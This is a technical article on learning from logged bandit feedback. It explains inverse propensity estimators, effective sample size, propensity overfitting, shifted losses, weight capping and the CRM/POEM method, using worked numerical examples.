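# Propensity overfitting and self-normalised estimators in learning from logged feedback

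## Learning from logs by reweighting past outputs

Learning from logged feedback is a form of machine learning in which a system improves by using records of what an earlier system did and how people responded. Search engines, advertising platforms and recommender systems collect such records in bulk and at little cost, and the same methods apply to programs that translate or write text. The log holds feedback only for the outputs that the earlier system gave, so judging a new system means estimating how it would have done in the earlier one's place. The usual way is to reweight the log so that an entry counts for more if the new system would have produced that output more often than the earlier system did. Propensity overfitting, a failure peculiar to this method, occurs when the learner improves the reweighted estimate by changing the total probability it gives to the logged outputs, without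 choosing better outputs. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named the problem and proposed a different estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights.

### What a log contains

When someone visits a website that shows one advertisement per visit, the site's information about the visitor and the page forms the context, x. A system called the logging policy, written $h_0$, assigns a probability to each available advertisement and draws one of them, y. The site records whether the visitor clicks, but it cannot find out how the same visitor would have responded to any other advertisement. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a player learns only the payout from the lever they pulled.

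In supervised learning, each example comes with the correct answer, so one can compute the loss of any output, including outputs no system has given. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe a log, by contrast, as biased, because the outputs the earlier system favoured appear too often, and incomplete, because feedback on the rest is missing.

Online learning has the same partial feedback, but the learner decides what to show next, so it can try an advertisement whose effect is still uncertain. An A/B test also gathers new data, by trying each candidate system on real users. A learner limited to a log can do neither, but it can evaluate poor candidates without exposing users to them, and it can reuse the same log to compare any number of candidates and training settings.

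Each log entry consists of a context $x$, an output $y$, a loss $δ$ and a propensity $p$. The loss is the feedback expressed as a number, where lower is better. The propensity is $h_0(y \mid x)$, the probability that the logging policy would choose that output in that context. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) published a log of this form from the advertising company Criteo. For each of more than 103 million banner advertisements, it records the products displayed, the clicks, and the probability that Criteo's partly random system would put together that banner.

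### The inverse propensity estimator

The new system is the target policy, h. Its risk is the loss one would expect from deploying it, averaged over contexts and over the outputs it would draw:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y h(y \mid x)\,\delta(x,y)$$

$$\phantom{R(h)} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y h_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{h(y \mid x)}{h_0(y \mid x)}\,\delta(x,y)$$

The second line only multiplies and divides by $h_0(y \mid x)$, but it turns the risk into an average over outputs drawn by the logging policy, and the log is a sample of exactly those. Replacing the expectation by an average over the n entries gives the inverse propensity estimator, or IPS:

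$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{h(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

The ratio $w_i$ is the importance weight, which exceeds 1 when the target policy gives the logged output a higher probability than the logging policy did.

A case with one context and two outputs, A and B, can be checked by hand.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity under the logging policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
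| Probability under the target policy | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 3 | 1 |
| Importance weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Loss times weight | 1.5 | 3 |

The target policy's true risk is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The plain average of the logged losses tends to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, which is the logging policy's risk. The weighted losses average 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. This estimator is called unbiased because its average over all the logs that the logging policy might have produced equals the true risk. The estimate from a single log can still be wrong. Ten entries with eight As and two Bs give 1.80, but nine As and one B give 1.65, and seven As and three Bs give 1.95.

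This works only if the propensities are correct. Suppose the log records 0.4 for B where the true figure is 0.2. B's weight falls to 1.5, and the estimate averages 1.5 however long the log grows. The mean importance weight over the log, S, provides a partial check. Its expected value is 1 for any policy fixed in advance, because the sum of $h_0 \cdot h/h_0$ over outputs is the sum of h, which is 1. With the wrong propensity in this example, S averages 0.7. Lefortier and colleagues ran the check on the Criteo log with a series of test policies, each a mixture of the logging policy and a uniformly random one. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018), another study of advertising logs, uses propensities estimated from the data as well as recorded ones.

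The logging policy must also have given some probability to every output the target policy might choose. If it had always shown A, every entry would have weight 0.4 and loss 3, and the estimate would stay at 1.2 however much data was logged, because it would omit B's share of the risk. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on sampling methods, gives the exact requirement: the sampling probability must be positive wherever the target probability times the quantity under study is not zero. A logging policy that gives every output some probability meets this requirement for any target policy and any loss. If the logging policy gives some outputs no probability, Swaminathan and Joachims point out, it is easy to construct cases in which learning from the log stays sub-optimal even with unlimited data.

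Much of the literature uses rewards, where higher is better. A reward is a loss with its sign reversed, and the importance weights are the same for both.

| | With losses | With rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | δ | r = −δ |
| Logging and target policy | $h_0$, h | $π_0$, π |
| Expected feedback | risk R, to minimise | value V = −R, to maximise |
| Over-optimistic estimate | too low | too high |

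The names of the estimators vary too. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, use rewards rather than losses and note that survey statisticians call IPS the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Negating a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click gives losses of −1 and 0. Losses of 0 for a click and 1 for no click rank the outcomes in the same order but are higher by 1, and adding a constant can change how IPS ranks policies on a finite log.

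### Small propensities and effective sample size

An output with propensity $h_0$ contributes $h_0 (h/h_0)^2 δ^2 = h^2 δ^2 / h_0$ to the mean square of the weighted loss. Halving the propensity doubles that contribution, and as the propensity approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit. If the logging policy in the two-output case gives B a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, B's weight rises to 60. A log of 100 entries then contains one B on average, and a log with exactly one gives the correct estimate of 1.80. But about 37 per cent of such logs contain no B and give 1.21, while those with two Bs give 2.39. The estimator is still unbiased, but its estimates vary so much that it is hardly usable.

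Real logs can be far worse than this. The propensity of a Criteo banner with several products is calculated by multiplying one probability per slot, so it shrinks quickly as slots are added. Lefortier and colleagues report an average inverse propensity of about 12 for one-slot banners. For six-slot banners, with some 14 million recorded impressions, the average is about 3.5 billion and the largest value is 2.3 × 10¹⁵. They caution that the usual confidence intervals, which assume that the average of many entries follows a bell curve, are probably invalid for banners with four or more slots. The probability of a sentence is likewise calculated by multiplying one probability per word. The common first remedy is to cap the weights, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

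The variance depends on the target policy as well as on the log. One log can support a precise estimate for a policy close to the logging policy and a nearly worthless one for a policy that prefers rarely tried outputs. The standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Owen derives the effective sample size $n_e$ by treating the losses as independent with variance $σ^2$ and the weights as fixed numbers. The weighted average of the losses then has variance $σ^2 / n_e$, the same as a plain average of $n_e$ losses. Equal weights give $n_e = n$, and if one weight dominates the others, $n_e$ falls towards 1. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) suggests reading $n_e$ as the number of full-information examples that the log can yield.

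The ten-entry log with eight As and two Bs has weights that sum to 10 and squared weights that sum to 20, so its effective sample size is 5. With B's propensity at 0.01, a log of 99 As and one B has an effective sample size of about 2.8. In an example from Owen, 10,000 simulated draws have an effective sample size of about 4.9 because a single draw carries 43 per cent of the total weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates learned treatment policies for stroke patients and reports an effective sample size of 93.6 for one policy, about 0.2 per cent of the 44,894 patients in the records. The paper cites 10 per cent as a common practical minimum.

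A low $n_e$ is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high $n_e$ is weaker evidence in its favour. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) start from the underlying definition, which compares the variance of the reweighted estimate with the variance from sampling the target directly. Deriving the formula above from that definition takes several approximations, which remove the loss from it. The same log can therefore give a good estimate for one loss and a poor estimate for another, with the same $n_e$. The formula also never gives a value below 1, even when the true variance is infinite.

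A high $n_e$ can be misleading. In the log of 100 As and no B, all the weights are equal, so $n_e$ is 100, the highest possible value, but the estimate of 1.21 is a third below the true risk. The mean weight shows the problem, because it is 0.40 instead of 1. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) therefore checks $n_e$, the mean weight and the width of the confidence interval, and recommends starting any training from a policy close to the logging policy.

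### Control variates

The mean weight can also help correct an estimate by serving as a control variate, a quantity with a known expected value that tends to rise and fall with the estimate. If the mean weight is above its expected value in a given sample, the estimate is probably too high as well, and we can remove part of the error.

In the ten-entry logs with the original propensities, nine As and one B give a mean weight of 0.75 and an estimate of 1.65. Seven As and three Bs give 1.25 and 1.95. Both numbers are low when B is scarce and high when it is plentiful. Now replace the estimate by

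$$\hat R(h) - b\,(S - 1)$$

for some constant b chosen beforehand. Since S − 1 averages zero, the correction leaves the estimator unbiased. With b = 0.6 it turns 1.65 into 1.80 and 1.95 into 1.80, so that the error disappears. It disappears completely only because there are two outputs with fixed losses, and a straight line always fits two points. With more outputs, or noisy feedback, a control variate removes the part of the error that varies with the weights and leaves the rest. One can also divide the estimate by S instead of subtracting a multiple of S − 1, which gives the self-normalised estimator. Division introduces a bias that fades as the log grows.

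### A target policy fixed before the log is seen

So far we have treated the target policy h as fixed. The proof that IPS is unbiased averages over all possible logs for a fixed h, so it holds only if the choice of h did not depend on the log. This is true when we evaluate a finished system on a log that was not used to build it, but not when we train on the log, because training changes h in response to the log.

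The direction of the resulting error is predictable. Let $\hat h$ be the policy with the lowest estimated risk on the log and $h^*$ the policy with the lowest true risk. On every log $\hat R(\hat h) \le \hat R(h^*)$, simply because $\hat h$ is the minimiser. Averaging over logs, and using the fact that $h^*$ does not depend on them, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(\hat h)\big] \;\le\; R(h^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat h)\big]$$

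On average, then, the estimated loss of the chosen policy is too low or at best correct. Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) prove this in terms of rewards in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, and show that the average estimate can equal the average true value only if the same policy comes out best on every possible log. They also cover the more realistic case of a learner that takes small steps and never reaches the minimum. Even one small enough gradient step from a policy chosen independently of the log makes the estimate over-optimistic on average, provided that the gradient varies from log to log. They also show that the gap has no general limit, because even with non-negative rewards there are environments in which the selected policy's estimated value is arbitrarily large and its true value arbitrarily small.

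Evaluating on fresh data helps avoid overstating a policy's gain. For this reason, *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* picked the best advertisements from a week of logs in April 2018 and estimated the gain on the three days that followed. But a second log doesn't change the training, where every step still follows an estimate computed on the first. Ordinary supervised learning overfits too, because a model fits chance patterns in its training losses. With a reweighted log, the learner can also adjust the importance weights, since h is the numerator of each one. It can therefore move the estimate through the weights alone, whatever the quality of the outputs.

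## How a learner can lower its estimated risk without choosing better outputs

When every loss lies between −2 and −1, no policy can have a true risk below −2, but an inverse propensity estimate computed from a log can be −12.5. Swaminathan and Joachims count this as one of two anomalies in the estimator. The other is that adding 2 to every loss raises the true risk of every policy by 2, but can raise one policy's estimate by 20 and leave another's unchanged. A learner that searches for the lowest estimate can therefore choose a policy whose estimate is badly wrong.

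### Copying the log

Swaminathan and Joachims introduce propensity overfitting with an example that has k inputs and k outputs, both numbered from 1 to k. The correct output for each input is the one with the same number, which has a loss of −2. Every other output has a loss of −1. The logging policy ignores the input and picks an output uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/k. The learner may choose any rule that assigns one output to each input. The best rule chooses the correct output for every input and has a true risk of −2.

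If no input occurs twice in the log, one of the available rules repeats the logged output for every input. It gives each logged output a probability of 1, so every importance weight is 1/(1/k) = k. Every loss is −1 or lower, so the estimate is −k or lower. With a thousand outputs, the estimated risk would be at most −1,000, although the rule only repeats random choices. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, an overfitted estimate cannot fall below the smallest possible loss. Repeated inputs weaken the effect, but if a log of n entries has l distinct inputs, some rule still has an estimate of −kl/n or lower.

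In a small example, a log has four entries with distinct inputs, and each input has ten possible outputs. Every propensity is 0.1. The logged losses are −2, −1, −1 and −1, and the −2 is from the one entry where the logging policy happened to choose the correct output.

| Policy | Weights of the four entries | Mean weight S | Estimated risk | True risk on these inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random, as the logging policy did | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1.25 | −1.1 |
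| Copy every logged output | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | −12.5 | −1.25 |
| Give the correct output every time | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | −5 | −2 |
| Avoid every logged output | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.75 to −1 |

A learner that minimises the estimated risk selects the copier. The copier's estimated risk is 7.5 lower than the correct policy's, but its true risk is 0.75 higher.

The estimate is the product of S and the weighted average of the logged losses. The average always lies within the range of the losses, and is −2 for the correct policy and −1.25 for the copier. S can be as high as 10 in this log, and higher in logs with smaller propensities. A learner can lower the estimate by choosing better outputs, which lowers the average. When losses are negative, it can also lower the estimate by giving more probability to the logged outputs as a whole, which raises S. The copier has a worse average than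 the correct policy, but its S is four times as high, so its estimate is lower.

The correct policy's estimate of −5 is also out of range, because by chance one of the four logged outputs is correct, where random choice would average one in ten. For logs of this kind, the estimate is −5 times the number of correct outputs. That number averages 0.4, so the estimate averages −2, as it should. About 66 per cent of such logs contain no correct output and give an estimate of 0. Swaminathan and Joachims first wrote that the best rule's estimate concentrates around −2. After a reviewer queried this, they amended it to "around -2 or larger", which fits a log that is short compared with the number of outputs.

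### Adding a constant to every loss

Adding a constant C to every loss adds C times the weight to every term of the estimate:

$$\hat R_{\delta + C}(h) = \hat R_{\delta}(h) + C\,S(h)$$

Adding a constant C to every loss raises the true risk by C. An estimator is equivariant if its estimate also rises by exactly C, and the inverse propensity estimator does so only where S equals 1. In supervised learning, the average loss of every policy rises by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Here, the copier's estimate rises by 10C and the avoiding policy's stays the same, so which policy has the lower estimate depends on C.

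| Estimated risk | Losses as logged | 1.5 added | 2 added | 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every logged output | −12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Give the correct output every time | −5 | −1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Avoid every logged output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 2 to every loss gives the usual error count, 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. The correct policy then has the same estimate as any policy that avoids every logged output. Of the 10,000 rules that assign one output to each of the four inputs, 7,290 have an estimate of exactly 0 because they avoid the three wrong outputs in the log. With 3 added, the correct policy has a higher estimate than the avoiding policy. With 1.5 added, the correct logged output has a negative loss and the wrong ones have positive losses, so the correct policy has a lower estimate than both the copier and the avoiding policy. It still shares the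 lowest estimate with 728 other rules, because the log does not contain the correct output for three of the inputs.

The constant matters because outputs absent from the log add nothing to the estimate, however much probability a policy gives them, so they in effect count as having a loss of 0. They look perfect if 0 is the best possible loss and as bad as possible if 0 is the worst, in which case the learner gains by copying logged outputs. In their earlier paper on counterfactual risk minimisation, Swaminathan and Joachims warned that with non-negative losses a policy that avoids the whole log gets the best possible estimate, with an empirical variance of zero. They therefore rescale all losses to lie between −1 and 0. For the four-entry log this means adding 1, which turns the losses into −1, 0, 0 and 0. The copier and the correct policy then tie at −2.5. Rescaling removes the advantage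 of copying the worst outputs, but the learner still gains by copying an output only slightly better than the worst, because its loss is still negative.

The zero point of a loss is a convention. Whether a correct output counts as −2 or 0 doesn't affect which of two policies anyone prefers, but it does affect which policy training produces. One reviewer of the self-normalisation paper disputed that this was an anomaly, arguing that the formula averages the loss times the weight, so there was no reason to expect it to follow a shift in the loss alone. The reviewer was right about the formula, and a shift leaves the estimator unbiased, but the trained policy still shouldn't depend on a convention.

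Adding or subtracting a small constant from every reward can change the result. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, trained neural networks on logs made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The system chose a label and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. In one version they added 0.1 to every reward, so even wrong labels had a positive reward and the network gained by copying them. In the other they subtracted 0.1, so wrong labels had a negative reward. The networks trained on the raised rewards did much worse. On one of the two logs, those trained on the lowered rewards did about as well as the best method in the comparison. The results come from one dataset and a single run per setting. They also point out that lowering the rewards works because classification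 has one right answer, so subtracting any constant between 0 and 1 leaves right labels with a positive reward and wrong labels with a negative one. In general the constant needed differs from context to context, and finding it is about as hard as predicting the rewards.

### The mean weight after training

The four-entry log shows why S can be far from its expected value of 1 after training. If we choose one of the 10,000 rules before seeing the log, each of its four outputs has a one in ten chance of matching, so S is 2.5 times the number of matches and averages 1. All four outputs match in only one log out of 10,000. But for every possible log, exactly one rule matches completely. That rule has an S of 10, and training on negative losses always selects it. If we drew a second log for the same inputs, the selected rule's S on that log would again have an expected value of 1, because the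 rule was chosen without using it.

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill observe in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) that the usual training objective does nothing to keep the sample's mean weight, S, close to its expected value of 1. Swaminathan and Joachims use S as a diagnostic, and treat a value far from 1 as a sign that the estimated risk is also far off. They mention that one could calculate how far S is likely to stray by chance and reject policies beyond that limit, but they prefer to change the estimator.

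For a fixed rule and a log like the one above, S has a standard deviation of 1.5. The correct policy's 2.5 is therefore unremarkable, but the copier's 10 is six standard deviations above the expected value of 1. Real policies are harder to judge, and *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* notes that there is no precise guideline for rejecting an estimate based on its mean weight.

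The copier's effective sample size is 4 out of 4, so only S shows the problem. In other cases only the effective sample size does. One example is a policy that gives the correct output for the first input with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives wrong outputs that are not in the log. Its weights are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so S is exactly 1, but the effective sample size is only 1 out of 4. Its estimated risk is −2, the best true risk any policy could have, but its true risk is −1.1, the same as choosing at random.

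Liu and colleagues study this second pattern, in which weight moves from one kind of context to another. The expected weight is 1 for each context as well as over the whole log. In a hospital's records, very sick patients tend to have poor outcomes under any treatment. A policy that avoids the treatments recorded for them gives those records a weight near zero, so the estimate comes mostly from healthier patients, even though the policy has no influence on who arrives at the hospital. Extra weight on the healthier patients can keep the overall S near 1, and if the policy avoids only a small group, the effective sample size hardly changes either.

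Liu and colleagues argue that keeping part of the log for validation is generally not enough to catch this when the same kind of estimator scores the policy on both parts. If the policy prefers treatments that doctors rarely gave to the sickest patients, the validation part will probably also contain few records of those patients receiving them, and the poor outcomes will be missing from both estimates. They report finding this in their experiments even when the training objective penalised variance.

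The expected mean weight of 1 also depends on the logging policy covering every output that the learned policy might choose. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a recommender system whose learned policy can place probability outside the range that the logging policy explored. The expected mean weight is then below 1, and the learner can make it arbitrarily small by moving the learned policy further outside that range.

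### Loss overfitting, wrong rewards and high variance

Swaminathan and Joachims call the ordinary kind of overfitting "loss overfitting". For example, a learner may come to favour an advertisement because two visitors clicked on it by accident. The four-entry log has no such accidents, because a correct output always has a loss of −2 and a wrong one always has a loss of −1. The only randomness is in which outputs the logging policy drew, and this is enough to give the copier the lower estimated risk.

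A better definition of the loss would not fix this problem, because the estimate can be wrong even when every loss in the log is correct and well chosen. The copier would fail on its own measure, since its average loss when deployed on the four inputs would be −1.25, far from the estimated −12.5. A badly chosen reward causes a different failure. An advertising system trained on clicks may learn to favour misleading advertisements, because a click does not show whether the visitor was glad to have clicked, but the company would still record many clicks if it deployed that system.

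A reviewer of the self-normalisation paper asked how propensity overfitting differs from high variance, since too little exploration causes both. Small propensities worsen both problems, but propensity overfitting also occurs in the four-entry log, which comes from a uniform logging policy and has no unusually small propensities. Brandfonbrener and colleagues separate the two problems by considering a policy flexible enough to fit each log entry on its own. This policy minimises the estimate by giving a logged output probability 1 if its loss is negative and 0 if its loss is positive. The size of the weight does not affect that choice, so more even logging reduces variance but does not prevent propensity overfitting.

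They note that Swaminathan and Joachims gave an example of propensity overfitting but no formal definition, and propose a broader quantity, bandit error. This is the expected difference in true value between a policy trained on the log and one trained on the same contexts with the rewards of all outputs visible. It leaves out errors that come from noisy rewards or too few contexts, since those also affect the policy with full feedback. Bandit error can be negative. If the logging policy was nearly optimal and the feedback very noisy, a learner may do better by copying the logging policy than by relying on the rewards.

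Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a thought experiment to find the cause of bandit error. A logging policy chooses between two outputs by tossing a coin, and a second log records the other output and its reward for every entry. The environment is the same, so the best policy is the same, and a good training objective should allow one policy to be optimal on both logs. They call such an objective action-stable. The inverse propensity estimate is not action-stable if all losses are negative, because a fully flexible learner copies whichever log it has and so learns opposite policies from the two.

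For problems with two outputs they derive a minimum cost of failing it. Let τ be the smallest probability that the logging policy gives to either output, $Δ_r(x)$ the gap between the two expected rewards in context x, and $p_u(x)$ the probability that the objective is unstable there. A fully flexible policy trained on the inverse propensity estimate then falls short of the best policy, on the training contexts themselves, by an average of at least

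$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_u(x)\,\Delta_r(x)\big]$$

τ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the logging policy chooses by a fair coin toss, so the most even exploration gives the largest guaranteed loss.

A longer log does not necessarily help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider a policy that treats each new context like the nearest one in the log. They construct noiseless problems in which this policy, trained on the weighted estimate, can fall short of the best policy by half the range of the rewards, however long the log gets. With full feedback, the same kind of policy becomes optimal as the log grows. They were unable to prove a similar result for neural networks, though they expect one to hold. If the learner can choose only from a small, finite set of policies, its expected shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of log entries. Propensity overfitting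 therefore requires a learner that can adjust its probabilities separately for each entry, or nearly so.

### Shifted losses in simulated logs

To measure the effect, Swaminathan and Joachims needed logs for which they also knew the correct answers, so they made them from four public datasets for multi-label classification, in which a system decides whether each of several labels applies to an item. An output is a complete set of these decisions, so 22 labels give about 4.2 million possible outputs. Their logging policy was a conditional random field, which here amounts to a separate logistic regression for each label, trained on 5 per cent of the data. They passed the training items through it four times, drawing an output for each item on each pass and recording its propensity and the number of wrong labels. The logs did not identify which labels were wrong.

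The learner was POEM, which minimises a capped inverse propensity estimate plus a variance penalty. Swaminathan and Joachims trained it once with the losses shifted to be positive and once with them shifted to be negative, and held out a quarter of each log to choose POEM's settings. They repeated the procedure ten times, each time with a new logging policy trained on another random 5 per cent, and averaged the number of wrong labels per item on a separate test set.

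| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 6 | 14 | 22 | 4 |
| Training items | 1,211 | 1,500 | 21,519 | 23,149 |
| Test loss, logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| Test loss, POEM with positive losses | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
| Test loss, POEM with negative losses | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Test loss, training on all correct labels | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

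With positive losses, POEM did worse than the logging policy on three of the four datasets and only slightly better on Yeast. On TMC it got more than 17 of the 22 labels wrong, whereas tossing a coin for each label would get 11 wrong. It was also worse than coin-tossing on LYRL. The mean weight was 0.175 on LYRL and 0.000 to three decimal places on TMC, so on TMC the learned policy gave almost no probability to the logged outputs. The logging policy got fewer than four labels wrong on average there, so a policy that avoids its outputs has to give up many correct labels.

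Across the four datasets, the mean weight ranged from 0.000 to 0.274 with positive losses and from 1.230 (on LYRL) to 5.352 with negative losses. On TMC it was 2.802 with negative losses. Test performance was far better with negative losses, and POEM beat the logging policy on all four datasets. In their reply to the reviewers, Swaminathan and Joachims gave ten separate results for Yeast. These range from 4.206 to 4.831 for POEM and from 5.397 to 5.792 for the logging policy, so the improvement on Yeast does not depend on a few lucky runs.

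The earlier paper had advised against positive losses, so their failure was to be expected. Using them is still an easy mistake, because a count of wrong labels is non-negative unless someone rescales it. The high mean weights with negative losses show that rescaling doesn't fully solve the problem. On a scale from −1 for all labels right to 0 for all labels wrong, an average output of the TMC logging policy has a loss of about −0.84. The learner can therefore lower its estimated risk by copying almost any logged output, even one with several wrong labels. Swaminathan and Joachims saw this in the trained models, whose parameters grew large as POEM pushed the probability of every training output with a negative loss towards 1. Copying a fairly good logging policy does limited harm, which helps to explain why POEM could improve on that policy despite overfitting the propensities. The self-normalised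 version of POEM did better than the original on all four datasets.

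## Capping the weights and penalising variance

Swaminathan and Joachims designed POEM to cap the importance weights and penalise variance, mainly to deal with small propensities. Both methods also limit how much a learner can gain by raising the mean weight S, but neither removes that gain.

### The cap and its bias

The capped estimator replaces every importance weight above a constant M with M:

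$$\hat R^M(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i \min\{M, w_i\}$$

The bias follows from multiplying the capped weight by the propensity, which gives $\min\{M h_0, h\}$. On average, then, the capped estimate is the risk of the target policy after cutting each of its probabilities to at most M times the logging policy's. The part cut off counts as having a loss of 0:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R^M(h)\big] - R(h) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \max\{0,\; h(y \mid x) - M h_0(y \mid x)\}\,\delta(x,y)$$

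In the two-output case, B has a propensity of 0.01 and a target probability of 0.6, so its weight is 60. Capping the weight at 10 has the same effect on the expected estimate as reducing B's target probability to 0.1, and the expected estimate falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Logs of 100 entries with no B, one B and two Bs now give 1.21, 1.30 and 1.39 instead of 1.21, 1.80 and 2.39. The estimates vary much less, but around the wrong value. The cap makes the policy look better than it is because the losses here are positive, whereas with negative losses it would make a policy look worse, which is a safer mistake.

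A smaller M reduces variance but increases bias. If M is so small that it caps every weight, every policy has the same estimate, M times the average logged loss. As a rule of thumb, Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M to the largest propensity in the log divided by the smallest. In their experiments, they used the 90th percentile of the propensities divided by the 10th. An older variant, in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010), instead puts a floor τ under the propensity, so the weight becomes $h/\max\{p, τ\}$.

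In the four-entry log, a cap of 5 changes the copier's estimate from −12.5 to −6.25 and the correct policy's from −5 to −2.5. For any cap M up to 10, the two estimates are −1.25M and −0.5M, so a lower cap narrows the gap between them, but the copier's estimate is still 2.5 times the correct policy's. The cap limits S to M, and a learner gains nothing by raising a weight past the cap, but it still gains by raising every logged output's weight up to it. The rule of thumb sets M to 1 here because all the propensities are equal, and no policy can then have a lower estimate than the logging policy's −1.25.

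### From a bound to a training objective

Capping treats all policies alike, although the estimate varies less for policies close to the logging policy. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore look for an upper bound on the true risk that is tighter for policies whose estimates vary less.

Let $u_i = δ_i \min\{M, w_i\}$ be the capped, weighted loss of entry i, and let $\mathrm{Var}_h(u)$ be the sample variance of these numbers. If every loss lies between −1 and 0, then $1 + u_i/M$ lies between 0 and 1. This allows them to apply an empirical Bernstein bound, an inequality that limits the distance between a sample mean and its expectation by using the variance observed in the sample. After undoing the scaling, they find that for n ≥ 16, with probability at least 1 − η, every policy h in the class $\mathcal H$ satisfies

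$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R^M(h) + \sqrt{\frac{18\,\mathrm{Var}_h(u)\,Q}{n}} + \frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1}$$

$$Q = \log\frac{10\,\mathcal N}{\eta}$$

The first term is the capped estimate. The second allows for chance variation in the weighted losses and is the only allowance that differs between policies. The third allows for the largest possible weight, so it grows with M, but it shrinks faster than the second as the log gets longer. Q measures the flexibility of the whole policy class. It depends mainly on the covering number $\mathcal N$, which is roughly the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class to within 1/n on 2n entries.

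The third term is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one has the lowest bound. Dropping it and replacing $\sqrt{18Q}$ with an adjustable constant λ gives the objective of counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM):

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal H}\left\{\hat R^M(h) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_h(u)}{n}}\right\}$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the plain capped estimate. The bound itself would require a large λ, since $\sqrt{18Q}$ is about 9.8 even for a class with a single policy and a 5 per cent chance of error. Swaminathan and Joachims instead choose λ by its results on held-out log entries, so the trained policy's score is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on its risk.

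The bound also holds for the copier, but is too loose to be useful. If the class contains rules that can match or miss each logged output separately, 2n entries allow $2^{2n}$ patterns, so Q is at least about 1.4n. The third term is then more than 20M however long the log becomes, although no true risk can be above 0. Replacing Q with a fixed λ removes the only part of the bound that accounts for the flexibility of the class.

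### Why the losses lie between −1 and 0

The last step of the proof relies on capping never lowering the expected estimate, which holds only if no loss is positive. With positive losses, the estimate being minimised tends to be below the true risk. The variance penalty does not discourage the policy that avoids the whole log, because that policy's estimated variance is zero. If we add 3 to every loss in the four-entry log, the correct policy scores 2.5 + 2.5λ and the avoiding policy scores 0, so a larger penalty widens the gap.

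Swaminathan and Joachims derive the scaling from a general inequality. For losses between a and b,

$$R(h) \;\le\; b + \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta - b)\,w\big]$$

where the expectation is over contexts and the logging policy's outputs. The two sides are equal if the logging policy covers every output. If it doesn't, the right-hand side treats the missing outputs as if they had the worst loss, b. Swaminathan and Joachims state that no tighter upper limit is possible without further assumptions. Subtracting b from each loss and dividing by b − a gives losses between −1 and 0, so that only the copying of logged outputs remains to be restrained.

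### POEM

POEM stands for Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models. Its policies have the form

$$h_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y'))}$$

where φ(x, y) is a list of numerical features of the context and output, and θ gives each feature a coefficient. Training adjusts θ to minimise the CRM objective.

The square root of the variance makes this awkward on a large log. Stochastic gradient training updates θ from a few entries at a time, which requires an objective that is a sum over entries, and the standard deviation depends on all of them jointly. Swaminathan and Joachims replace it with an upper bound that is such a sum. Both the square root and $-\bar u^2$, where $\bar u$ is the mean of the $u_i$, are concave, so each lies below its tangent line. Taking tangents at the current parameters $θ_0$ gives

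$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(u)} \;\le\; A\sum_i u_i + B\sum_i u_i^2 + C$$

$$A = \frac{-\bar u_0}{(n-1)\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_0}}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{2(n-1)\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_0}}$$

with $\bar u_0$ and $\mathrm{Var}_0$ calculated at $θ_0$, and C a constant that doesn't affect the minimisation. The two sides are equal at $θ_0$. POEM holds A and B fixed for one pass through the log, then recalculates them. The objective isn't convex, so training can stop at a local optimum.

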